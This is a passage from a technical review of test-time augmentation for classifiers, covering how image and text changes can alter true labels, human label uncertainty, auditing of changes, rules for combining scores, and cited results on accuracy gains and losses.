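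Even on the accepted frames, classifiers' median accuracy fell by 16 points on one collection of videos and 10 on the other when the researchers scored each group by its worst frame. This measure is severe because one bad frame out of about twenty counts as a failure, and averaging across the frames could do much better. Without the human review, the drop would have been only 1.8 and 1.1 points larger on the two collections for the classifier the researchers examined, so most of the instability came from the classifier and not from frames that showed something else.

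### Occlusion

Occlusion covers part of the picture, usually with a grey or black square. Its strength is the share of the picture covered, though the square's position matters too. Covering different parts in turn can show whether a classifier relies on a single detail or on the background. If the score for "cow" falls sharply when the square covers the grass, the classifier was probably relying on the grass rather than the animal.

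Covering a small square of a picture can change the right answer. The viceroy butterfly closely resembles the monarch but has an extra black line across its hindwing. If the square covers that line, nobody can tell which species is shown, even with 95% of the picture still visible. A square of the same size in a corner would leave the answer unchanged.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, describe what happens to human vision as the covered area grows. In an earlier experiment with five classes, people remained accurate until about half of an object was hidden. Beyond that point their accuracy fell quickly, down to chance when nothing was visible. Liu and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for training classifiers on heavily cropped pictures. It sets the confidence p that the classifier should have in the original label:

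p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)^k

where v is the visible share of the picture, p_min is the accuracy of guessing and k sets the shape of the curve. They found k = 2 a good match for human vision. With five classes and k = 2, p is 0.95 when a quarter of the picture is hidden, 0.80 at one half and 0.55 at three quarters.

The same curve could help a designer choose how much of a picture to cover at test time, but it assumes that people were certain of the label before the change and that one curve fits all pictures. Inputs that trigger re-scoring may well violate the first assumption, and the butterfly violates the second. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) lists human experiments on other changes, including noise, blur, contrast and rotation, but warns that many vision studies measured how fast people responded instead of how often they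 were right.

### Flips, rotations and rewritten text

A horizontal flip has no strength setting, and it is harmless for most animals but turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign. The safe range of rotation angles depends on the class. A 6 becomes a 9 after half a turn, but a 0 stays a 0 at any angle. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) describes a network that learns a separate range of rotations for each class. *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019) instead trains the network to recognise the rotation as well as the digit. Forcing the network to ignore rotation made learning harder and lowered its accuracy.

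Geometric changes are popular in training but less useful at test time. *StableTTA* (2026) advises against strong shifts and rotations because they make predictions vary too much, and considers mirror images and random crops unnecessary because they barely affect predictions. It also warns that mixing patches from several images may change the label.

For text, the equivalent of strength is how freely the program may reword the input. Dropping one word can reverse the sentiment of "not bad". *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small check by human readers on sentences from financial news. All the ordinary paraphrases kept the original label. When the researchers trained the paraphraser to fool a classifier, only 59% of its rewrites kept the label, as did 50% of those from a competing attack. The result for ordinary paraphrases is the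 relevant one for a re-scoring system, which doesn't try to fool its own classifier. The other two results suggest that selecting rewrites by their effect on the classifier risks changing the correct label.

### Why ambiguous inputs are different

For both the blurred sign and the covered butterfly, whether the change preserved the label depended on the input as well as the change. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines a change to a particular input as "semantic" if it alters that input's true class and "nuisance" if it doesn't. The same blur can therefore be a nuisance change for one photograph and a semantic change for another.

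This is a problem for entropy-triggered re-scoring because the trigger selects uncertain inputs, and some are uncertain because they lie close to the true boundary between two classes. If people can only just read a photograph as a 50, very little blur will make them read it as a 30.

To write this down, let qₖ(v) be the true probability of class k for a view v. Of all the signs that could have produced a picture like v, it is the share that belongs to class k. The bias that the changes introduce for input x is

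Bₖ(x) = E[qₖ(t(x))] − qₖ(x)

where E stands for the average over the changes t that the system may apply. If every change leaves the true probabilities alone, the bias is zero. Otherwise it affects even a perfect classifier, one that always returned the true probabilities, because averaging its scores over the altered views would give an answer that is off by Bₖ(x). More views of the same kind don't help. They reduce random variation around the average, but the average itself is in the wrong place.

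How far a change moves the true probability depends on where that probability starts. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the only possible answers are 50 and 30, and a mild blur weakens the evidence for 50 equally on every photograph, lowering the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), by 0.5. On a clear photograph, the true probability of 50 falls from 0.98 to 0.97, and 50 remains the best answer. On an ambiguous one, it falls about ten times as far, from 0.55 to 0.43, and the best answer becomes 30.

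A change can therefore pass a test on ordinary inputs and still do harm on the inputs that the trigger selects. Suppose 5% of all photographs are ambiguous, and the blur changes the correct answer on 20% of those but on only 0.1% of the others. In a random sample, a designer would see the correct answer change in about 1.1% of cases and might accept that. If the trigger selects 10% of the photographs, including all the ambiguous ones, the blur changes the correct answer on about 10% of those selected.

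Opposite changes can cancel some of the bias. In the ambiguous example, a change that raised the log-odds by 0.5 would give a probability of 0.67. The average of that and the 0.43 from the blur is 0.55, almost exactly the original value, although one of the two views has the wrong label. A designer can pair each brighter copy with a darker one, though their effects may not be equal. Blur and occlusion only remove detail, so they have no opposite to pair with. Some bias helps. Brightening an underexposed photograph may make a previously unreadable digit readable to people, which moves the probability towards the right class.

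*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) identifies a related assumption behind averaging, that a classifier's expected output over altered copies is close to its output for the original. It reports that this assumption failed systematically on small medical images. Bₖ(x) concerns what is true rather than what the classifier returns, and the classifier's output can change greatly even when an alteration leaves the correct answer as clear as before.

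One response is to tailor the changes to each input. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) describes InstaAug, which trains an extra module to choose as varied a range of transformations as possible without losing the information that identifies the class. On triggered inputs, however, the module has to detect that information in an input that the classifier could not classify with confidence.

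The argument about ambiguity does not apply when the classifier is unsure of an input that people find clear. For example, any driver could read the sign in a foreign typeface. It lies far from the true boundary, so mild blurring or brightening leaves the correct answer just as obvious, and the bias is close to zero. Re-scoring is most likely to help with such inputs, because an altered copy may look more like the training data. That may be why rewriting helped BERT in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. The classifier was trained on product reviews, so the tweets were unfamiliar to it, but they were presumably not hard for people to understand.

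The strength of the objection thus depends on how many triggered inputs are ambiguous to people, rather than only to the classifier. Entropy can't separate the two groups, but human readers can by labeling a sample of the triggered inputs. If nearly everyone agrees on the labels, mild changes pose little risk of altering the right answer.

### Models that keep their answer when the label changes

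If a change alters the correct answer, a good classifier should change its prediction, but researchers have found many cases in which classifiers do not. This matters for re-scoring because matching predictions across several views look like confirmation, even if the classifier would have made the same prediction whatever the picture showed.

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network that can run backwards. It converts a picture into a long list of numbers and classifies the picture using only a few of them, the logits. The conversion loses no information, so the researchers could combine the logits from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and run the network backwards to produce a new picture. The new picture looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. This worked for handwritten digits and for ImageNet,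 where all thousand probabilities stayed the same. The network's error rate on ImageNet, 29.5%, was similar to that of standard networks of the time. Using a different method, the researchers found the same failure in an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

They also tested what happens when a shortcut disappears. To each training digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they added one pixel whose position revealed the digit's class. A standard network made no errors on the training pictures but got 73.8% of the test pictures wrong when they lacked the extra pixel. In a second version, the background texture revealed the class during training but was random in the test, and the error rate reached 87.8%. Penalizing class information left in the ignored numbers reduced the reversible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the first test and from 73.7% to 60.0%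 in the second. A network that relies on the extra pixel would pass many stability checks, because blurring or covering the digit would not change its answer as long as the pixel remained.

Running the network backwards could produce pictures that differed from the originals by any amount, whereas re-scoring uses only mild changes. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported that small edits could also change the right answer without changing the classifier's prediction, and that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to such edits than ordinary classifiers.

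Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They wrote a program that took a digit from the MNIST test set, found the most similar digit of another class and copied over the differences. One version changed as few pixels as possible, 25.9 out of 784 on average when it succeeded. Another could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. Each version produced 100 altered digits. The researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

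Forty people then labelled the pictures. Each saw 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and the researchers counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new class. They then checked whether classifiers also switched to the new class. The table compares an ordinary network with five that had defences against small changes:

| Edit by the program | People agreed on a new class | Ordinary network gave the new class | Five defended networks gave the new class |
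|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 55% | 80% | 27% to 58% |
| All pixels, up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% to 19% |
| All pixels, up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% to 27% |

The last two columns cover only edits that changed the label people gave. Some of the five networks had defences against a different kind of edit from the one in the row. The labellers were reliable, since they all agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

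One network came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct prediction. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that a change of this size never alters the right answer, and the hand edits altered it 88% of the time.

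Tramèr and colleagues explain why no simple limit on the size of a change can solve this. Distances between pixel values don't match what people see, so some changes that preserve the class are larger than others that alter it. If a network's output stays the same for every change below a high limit, it will miss some changes that alter the class. With a low limit, its output will still change in response to some that don't. When they also trained networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the networks' labels matched people's more often, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

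Later work supports the trade-off. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested a network on the digits that Tramèr and colleagues had provided. The network agreed with people on 80.0% of them, but on only 57.9% after training against small hostile changes. Training on both kinds of example at once gave 71.0% agreement, and the network still withstood 79.0% of the hostile changes. This training needed labels from people. When Rauter and colleagues used the generating program's labels instead, an ordinary network's agreement with people dropped to 25.9% and its accuracy on unaltered digits to 7.9%.

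Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied pictures that lose their meaning while a classifier keeps its original answer. He added large, visible noise patterns to small photographs, choosing the noise to preserve that answer. The classifier gave it every time with a confidence near 1, while a second, separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the pictures. The second network is a stand-in for human viewers, and the only direct evidence from people is a pilot with five participants. Methods that flag unusual inputs by their low confidence caught none of the pictures, and an entropy trigger would also miss them because such confident predictions have low entropy.

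Borji and Tramèr's group both had to search for their pictures. Random noise or routine brightening will seldom produce the change of a few pixels that turns a 3 into a 5, so the studies don't measure how often everyday re-scoring fails. They do show that a stable prediction is weak evidence that the picture still supports it, particularly if the classifier was trained for stability.

### Inputs with no single right answer

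Some inputs have no agreed label even before they are changed. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured this disagreement on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. They recruited 2,571 people through an online marketplace to classify 200 images each. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image. Each image has a distribution of labels, such as 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% deer, instead of a single label.

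One can compare a classifier with these distributions by cross-entropy:

CE = −Σₖ hₖ ln pₖ

where hₖ is the share of people who chose class k and pₖ is the classifier's probability for it. The value is lowest when the two distributions are the same. Suppose people split evenly between cat and dog, and the classifier's first prediction is also (0.5, 0.5). Its cross-entropy is 0.69, the lowest possible for this image. Re-scoring changes the prediction to (0.9, 0.1). The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, but the cross-entropy rises to 1.20. The classifier now sounds surer and describes the picture less well.

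An ordinary test can hide this damage. If the image's official label is "cat", the new prediction counts as correct, and its higher confidence improves its score. Only a comparison with the human distribution shows that the first prediction was better. A designer who judges re-scoring by how much it lowers the entropy will favor the worse prediction on such inputs.

Peterson and colleagues found that classifiers trained on single labels did not reproduce human uncertainty. Some were unsure about pictures people agreed on, and others were confident about pictures that divided people. An entropy trigger will therefore select a mixture of clear and ambiguous pictures and miss some ambiguous ones. Training networks on the human distributions made them much less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on familiar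 pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar set.

Human distributions also have limits. The photographer of a blurry cat knew it was a cat, so people disagree because the tiny picture leaves out detail. Some disagreement will also come from people who clicked in haste, although the researchers removed participants who failed checks with obvious images. The estimate is also rough because it rests on only 51 judgments. If opinion is evenly split, the measured share will typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

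### Auditing the changes

A designer can check whether a change preserves the label by showing altered inputs to people. The sample should come from the triggered inputs, because those are the ones the system will alter. Some studies skip this step. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* calls its changes label-preserving by construction, but one of them crops the picture around a region that a lightweight automatic method selects as relevant. If that method picks the wrong region, the crop removes the answer. Kalita and Singh did audit their changes as part of their study.

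The labellers should not know the original label, the classifier's prediction or which change the system applied. They also need a "cannot tell" button. Nobody should see two versions of the same input, because a person who has read a sign in a sharp image will also be able to read it in a blurred version. Borji's materials for human tests follow this rule and include unaltered pictures to catch inattentive participants.

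Two separate groups need to label each original, because people disagree about ambiguous pictures even when nothing has changed. Suppose the two groups' majority labels differ on 12% of the originals, while the labels of originals and altered copies differ on 15%. The change then accounts for only about 3 percentage points, but without the second group the designer would attribute all 15 to it.

The same labels give an estimate of the bias. If 12 of 20 people read an original as 50 and 5 of another 20 read the blurred copy as 50, the estimate for that photograph is 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35. With so few people, it could easily be off by 0.15, so the designer should look for a pattern across many photographs, checking each class separately. A single average could hide a blur that turns 80s into 30s and a brightness change that turns 30s into 80s.

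To set the strength, the designer starts with a barely visible change, increases it until the labels begin to change, and then chooses a weaker setting. The designer must repeat this for each type of change and for combinations, because a blur and a contrast change that are each harmless may together make a digit unreadable. De Silva and colleagues tested each technique at only one strength and caution that milder or stronger settings might alter the results.

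The audit also needs proof that it can detect a problem. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* includes a control that removes the part of the picture containing the answer and checks that the model's support for the answer falls. A designer can test human labellers in the same way by including some signs with the digits covered. If the labellers still report a speed limit for those signs, they are guessing, and their other labels are weak evidence.

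Finding no label changes at all does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a single change, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. With 360 trials, the limit is about 0.8%. If a system makes 8 altered copies of each of 1,500 triggered inputs, up to 100 of the 12,000 views could have the wrong label at that limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials.

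The rule also requires independent trials. If the 360 altered pictures are six versions of each of 60 photographs, the trials are not independent, because a photograph near the boundary is likely to change its label in several of its six versions. In the worst case, the audit is equivalent to only 60 independent trials, and the limit rises to 5%.

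## Combining the scores, and the effect on error rates

Scoring the altered copies gives the system several sets of class probabilities for one input, which it must combine into one answer. The rule for combining them affects which class the system returns and how certain that answer looks. Re-scoring lowers the error rate only if it corrects more predictions than it makes wrong.

### Averages and votes

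Let pᵢ be the class probabilities from view i, with m views in all. The plain average is

p̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ pᵢ

Averaging and voting agreed on the road sign, but they can disagree, because voting doesn't take into account how narrowly each view's top class won. Suppose three views in a two-class problem give the first class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. The first class wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is only 0.40, so the second class wins under averaging.

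Whether voting or averaging is better here depends on why the third view is so different. If it is a crop that cut off a digit, voting limits the damage because the bad view counts for only one vote. Averaging is better if the third view is a brighter copy that made the digits readable, since it should then outweigh the two views on which the classifier was almost undecided.

Some systems average the logits and apply softmax afterwards, which gives extreme views even more influence. If three views give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.02, the average probability is 0.54 and the system predicts the first class. The log-odds are 1.39, 1.39 and −3.89, and their average of −0.37 converts to a probability of 0.41, so a system that averages logits predicts the second class. Several of the studies below average logits, so their results may not apply exactly to a system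 that averages probabilities.

### The entropy of an average

Averaging can't make a prediction more certain than the views are on average. The reason is the shape of the function −p ln p, which entropy adds up over the classes. Its second derivative is −1/p, which is negative for every positive p, so its graph always bends downwards. For such a function, called concave, the value at the average of several points is at least the average of the values at those points. Applying this to each class and adding up gives

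H(p̄) ≥ (1/m) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

The gap between the two sides is the mutual information from the first section, here a measure of how much the views disagree. Calling it D turns the inequality into an equation:

H(p̄) = (1/m) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + D

D is zero only if all views have the same probabilities. The entropy of the combined scores falls below the original's only if the views' average entropy is lower than the original's by more than D.

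For example, suppose the classifier gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.55 on the original input, and 0.90 and 0.30 on two altered copies. The three entropies are 0.688, 0.325 and 0.611. Their mean is 0.541, which is 0.147 below the original's entropy. The average probability is 0.583, which has an entropy of 0.679. This is 0.138 above the mean entropy because the three predictions disagree, so averaging the probabilities lowers the entropy by only 0.009 from the original.

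Kimura's result on squared error has the same form with the sign reversed. The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the views minus their mean squared distance from the average. When the views disagree, the average therefore has higher entropy and lower squared error than the views have on average, though not necessarily than the original has. In the example, the squared error falls from 0.203 for the original to 0.174 for the average if the first class is correct, and rises from 0.303 to 0.340 if the second class is correct. The entropy falls by the same 0.009 in both cases.

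Entropy is likely to fall somewhat on triggered inputs even if the changes are useless. The trigger selects originals with unusually high entropy, which may be partly due to chance, such as an unlucky alignment of the digits with the pixel grid. A second view of the same sign would then tend to have lower entropy, just as a student picked for an unusually bad exam result tends to do better on the next exam. A designer who compares entropy before and after re-scoring may mistake this drop for a benefit.

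### Keeping only the most certain views

Many systems discard the uncertain views and combine the rest. This lowers the mean entropy in the equation above simply because it removes the largest terms. If three views give one class probabilities of 0.55, 0.90 and 0.30, keeping only the most certain view leaves an entropy of 0.325, less than half that of the original input. If the third view were at 0.08 instead of 0.30, it would be the most certain, and the system would return the other class with a confidence of 0.92. Entropy cannot distinguish a confident correct view from a confident wrong one, because (0.90, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.90) have the same entropy.

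The simplest version of the rule chooses between two views. Enomoto, Hasegawa and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Adaptation Meets Image Enhancement*, call it logit switching. Their system runs each picture through an enhancer, a small network trained to make damaged pictures easier to classify. It then scores the original and enhanced pictures and keeps the prediction with the higher maximum softmax probability, so the stated confidence can never fall below that of the original picture.

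The researchers tested this on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. Most of their experiments also updated the networks during the test, so those gains don't come from switching alone. But one set of results, for three sizes of a network called DeiT, involved no updates. For the largest, with one of two enhancers, the error rate was 55.04% on the original pictures, 56.98% on the enhanced ones and 54.30% with switching. In all six pairings of classifier and enhancer, the error rate with switching was 0.15 to 1.20 percentage points lower than with the better version alone, so confidence gave some indication of which version to trust. The researchers did not report results for averaging the two predictions.

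Another experiment in the study shows that entropy can fall while accuracy stays almost the same or falls too. Four adaptation methods each adjusted only the enhancer and left the ResNet-50 classifier unchanged. Average entropy fell from 3.31 to between 2.88 and 3.03. The error rate rose from 76.60% to between 77.41% and 77.85% with three of the methods and barely changed with the fourth (76.56%).

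Larger sets of views are common with CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with written class names. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods under the same conditions. One experiment varied the share of views that two methods kept on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often misclassify. Keeping only the 10% of views with the most certain predictions, instead of all views, raised accuracy from 49.07% to 52.03% for one method and from 50.75% to 58.47% for the other. Both methods also adjust some parameters for each picture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting views.

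Huang and colleagues also tested ZERO, which leaves the model unchanged, keeps the 30% of views on which the model is most confident, and takes a vote among its predictions for them. Across four collections of unfamiliar photographs, including ImageNet-A, ZERO raised average accuracy from 57.20% to 60.93%. On pictures with severe artificial damage, it lowered accuracy from 25.51% to 22.95%. One likely reason is that a crop of a noisy picture is just as noisy, so the model can make the same mistake on all the views it is confident about, and selecting among them won't correct it.

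*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) attributes 18.94 points of accuracy on ImageNet-A to selecting views and −0.03 to adjusting parameters. The views were random crops covering 8% to 100% of the picture, so some missed the object entirely. Discarding the uncertain crops presumably removes many of those. A system that makes only mild changes has fewer useless views to discard and may gain much less from selection.

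They then looked at the errors that a better choice of views could fix, meaning pictures where the average was wrong but at least one view was right. These made up 49% to 73% of all errors. Over all pictures, the chance that a correct view had lower entropy than an incorrect one was 0.788, but on the fixable errors it was 0.503, which is close to chance. Selecting views by entropy gave the right answer on 20.15% of the fixable errors, compared with 17.17% for random selection and 84.03% for a selector given the correct labels.

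These figures cover only pictures whose averaged prediction is wrong, and a system in use can't tell which those are. Selecting these pictures also tends to select ones whose confident views are wrong. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tried to exclude this effect by using half of each picture's views to decide whether the average was wrong and the other half to test entropy. This removes coincidences between particular views, but both halves still come from the same picture, so when one half gives a wrong answer, the other often does too. The result shows that certainty is of little help on the errors that remain after averaging, but not how useful it is on triggered inputs in general.

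The system can also rank views by how it altered the picture to make them, which does not depend on the classifier. When the researchers ranked crops partly by how much of the picture they contained, average accuracy over 15 datasets rose from 63.2% to 64.2%, with gains on 14 of them. They tuned two settings for this rule and none for the entropy rule, and they say they have no explanation for the gain.

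For text, *STTA*, a paper on selective test-time augmentation, discards a rewrite only if it scores low on both confidence and similarity to the original. In one of the paper's examples, a negative film review calls the story and characters "nowhere near gripping enough". A program that deletes random words removed "nowhere", and the classifier then rated the review as very positive. The rule would keep this rewrite if its confidence was in the upper half, even though it reverses the meaning.

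### Which photographs flip

Counting the labels that re-scoring changes shows more than the net change in accuracy. Shanmugam and colleagues did this in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, making 30 versions of each picture by combining two mirror settings, five crops and three zoom levels, then averaging the logits. The net effect on accuracy was nearly always positive. For ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.65 points, but a little over a third of the changed labels were wrong afterwards. If that count leaves out changes from one wrong label to another, roughly 3 or 4 predictions in 100 became right and about 2 became wrong.

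Many of the harmful flips occurred because cropping and zooming favour small or off-centre objects. For example, the prediction for a picture labelled "palace" changed to "dome" because the dome fills more of a crop than of the full picture. The same mechanism corrects the prediction when the official label names the smaller object. Predictions for pictures with two objects, such as a piano and a trombone, flipped for a similar reason. Some of these changes are errors only according to the official label, since the palace picture does contain a dome.

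Other flips occurred between classes that look alike. For example, leatherback turtles and terrapins differ partly in size, which zooming in hides. On Flowers-102, a collection of flower photographs in 102 classes, roses gained most from re-scoring, because a crop still shows the texture of the petals. Bougainvilleas lost most, because some crops leave out the small white stamen that distinguishes them. A designer who cares about particular classes therefore has to count flips for each one.

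### Learned weights

If some changes help and others harm, the system can give them different weights. Shanmugam and colleagues learned the weights from labelled pictures, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. With zᵢₖ as the logit for class k from view i, the combined score is

sₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖ zᵢₖ

where no weight may be negative. The simpler version uses the same weight for every class, so 30 views need only 30 weights. The full version has one for each pair of view and class, which makes 30,000 on ImageNet, and there the researchers had only about 25 labelled pictures per class to learn from. Their procedure chose the simple version for ImageNet and the full one for Flowers-102.

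They also tried a second set of 128 views, which added changes in brightness, contrast, blur and many others. The table gives accuracies averaged over four networks. The "highest logit" rule takes, for each class, the largest logit from any view:

| Pictures and views | First pass only | Highest logit | Average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102, 30 views | 90.3% | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
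| ImageNet, 30 views | 71.5% | 72.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Flowers-102, 128 views | 90.4% | 86.9% | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| ImageNet, 128 views | 71.5% | 68.1% | 72.2% | 72.7% |

With the 30 standard views, learned weights raised accuracy by a point on the flowers dataset and not at all on ImageNet, so the plain average is hard to beat when the views are mild and similar. The highest-logit rule did worse than the average throughout. With 128 views, it also did worse than no re-scoring for every network and on two further datasets. Under this rule, one overconfident view can determine the prediction, and a larger set is more likely to contain such a view.

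The system could skip any change that received zero weight. On ImageNet, the 10% zoom received no weight for any network, which fits the label flips from palace to dome. In the larger set, crops, small shifts and blur received high weights, while brightness, contrast, shearing and covering part of the picture received zero. For ResNet-50, only 37 of the 128 views had any weight on ImageNet, and only 20 on Flowers-102. A change with zero weight isn't necessarily harmful, because it may only repeat what another change contributes. The researchers learned these weights on ordinary pictures, and brightening might be worth more on high-entropy ones.

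Learned weights can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the larger set of views gave 73.18% accuracy with learned weights and 73.41% with the plain average, compared with 74.37% without re-scoring. Kimura gives a theoretical reason for caution. He derived a formula for the weights that minimise the squared error, but it requires inverting a matrix of how strongly the views' errors are correlated. Because all views pass through the same network, they mostly make the same errors, and inverting the matrix then magnifies small inaccuracies in it.

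Suppose two views have mean squared errors of 0.20 and 0.21, and the mean product of their errors is 0.195. The best weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. If chance in the sample had swapped the two mean squared errors, the weights would have swapped too. Which view gets most of the weight therefore depends on a difference of 0.01, and a few hundred labelled examples may not be enough to measure a difference that small.

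Selecting a few views is an alternative to weighting all of them. A greedy search repeatedly adds the change that most improves accuracy on labelled data. Using three of the 128 changes, it averaged 72.6% on ImageNet, almost the same as the learned weights, though it gained less on flowers. Shanmugam and colleagues also describe a method by Kim and colleagues (2020) that chooses changes separately for each picture. It trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) after each change, then uses the changes with the lowest predicted loss. Shanmugam's group also tried predicting the weights from each picture, but this always did worse than fixed weights.

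They report that re-scoring helped more on datasets with more training examples per class, with a correlation of 0.95. This conflicts with an earlier finding, relayed by Kimura, that the gain shrinks as the training set grows. The correlation appears to rest on only four datasets, which also differ in many other ways, so it isn't safe to predict the gain on a new classifier from either pattern.

### Several versions of the same text

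The number of altered copies can determine whether helpful flips outnumber harmful ones. In *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation*, Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not with 92.3% accuracy. They changed one random word per comment, for instance by deleting it or replacing it with a synonym, and averaged the logits of the original and altered comments.

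On average, harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones with a single altered copy, but helpful flips outnumbered harmful ones with four copies, each made by a fresh random application of the same change. With four copies, all nine kinds of word change raised accuracy, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Sixteen copies, four from each of four kinds of change, raised it by 0.8 to 1.0 points, only slightly more than four copies did. Changes to single letters never helped consistently. The study's discussion mentions an accuracy of up to 93.7%, which would be a gain of 1.4 points, larger than any in its results.

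Lu and colleagues suggest that helpful flips are systematic and harmful ones more random. If one odd word caused a comment to be misclassified, several different edits may change the prediction in the same way. When the original prediction was right, usually only one edit spoils it, and the other copies outvote the copy with that edit. They measured how often the copies' predictions overlapped, and the average was 0.51 for helpful flips and 0.23 for harmful ones.

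This explanation is plausible but incomplete. It should apply equally to four copies made by four different kinds of change, since one unlucky edit would again be in the minority, but no such combination gave a significant gain. Whether small edits help also depends on the setting. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, BERT lost accuracy when a program inserted or substituted up to ten words per text.

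### Medical images that re-scoring made harder

The largest losses come from *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, a study from April 2026. It tested four classifiers on three sets of medical images from MedMNIST, a collection of small standardised pictures. The changes were flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, colour changes and blur. The table compares accuracy on the original picture with accuracy after averaging 50 altered views:

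| Classifier | Tissue slides | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3% → 46.0% | 67.3% → 66.9% | 74.7% → 67.1% |
| Simple neural network | 50.4% → 49.9% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 79.5% → 70.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 94.5% → 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 55.4% | 74.2% → 75.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, by as much as 31.6 points, and rose by 1.6 points in the other. Three of the 11 losses are under a point, and the smallest, 0.1 points, is about two of the 2,005 skin images. The large losses on tissue and blood cells are far too large to be due to chance. A poor combination rule can't explain them either, because averaging, voting and weighting views by confidence gave similar results.

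The more likely cause of these losses is that the classifiers had trained only on unaltered pictures, not that the changes altered the right answers. A slide of tissue has no natural top or bottom, so a flipped one shows the same disease. The two convolutional networks also use batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network by averages stored during training, and those averages may not fit altered pictures. The study names this mismatch as the main mechanism, but its evidence is mixed. Re-estimating the averages from altered pictures helped on blood cells but did further harm on tissue, and the two classifiers without batch normalization still lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells.

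The pictures measure only 28 by 28 pixels, so a slight rotation or crop changes a large share of each one. Larger pictures may lose less accuracy, according to the study. Its main results also leave the original picture out of the average, unlike the procedure described here. A follow-up experiment included the original, but this helped little when the original had a small weight. With one altered view, ResNet-18's accuracy loss on blood cells shrank from 21.1 points to 2.6. With ten, it shrank only from 9.2 to 7.2, because the original had just one eleventh of the weight.

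According to the study's abstract, accuracy gets worse as more views are added. But in its results, accuracy drops most sharply when a single altered view replaces the original, by up to 43 points for ResNet-18 on tissue, and partly recovers as the number of views grows. This would be expected if averaging removes random variation but leaves a systematic error. The paper has one author, and its code is in a repository named AI-Scientist-v3, which suggests that an automated system may have done some of the research, so independent replication would be more useful than usual.

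Calibration also improved in some cases and worsened in others. ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.039 for ResNet-18 on skin lesions, the one case where accuracy rose. The small convolutional network on blood cells had been well calibrated, but its ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.136 and its accuracy fell by almost 15 points.

Despite these reservations, the study clearly shows that re-scoring can be unsafe even when people would give the altered pictures the same label. The classifier must also be able to classify those pictures accurately. A designer can check this easily by measuring the classifier's accuracy under each change separately before averaging the scores.

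### When helpful flips outweigh harmful ones

A short calculation shows why the same repair and spoil rates can help one classifier and hurt another. Let e be the share of predictions that are wrong before re-scoring. Let r be the repair rate, the share of those wrong predictions that become right, and s the spoil rate, the share of right predictions that become wrong. After re-scoring, the error rate is

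e(1 − r) + (1 − e)s

It is lower than e exactly when

e × r > (1 − e) × s

or, put another way, when r/s exceeds (1 − e)/e, the number of right predictions for each wrong one. A change from one wrong class to another counts as neither a repair nor a spoiled prediction.

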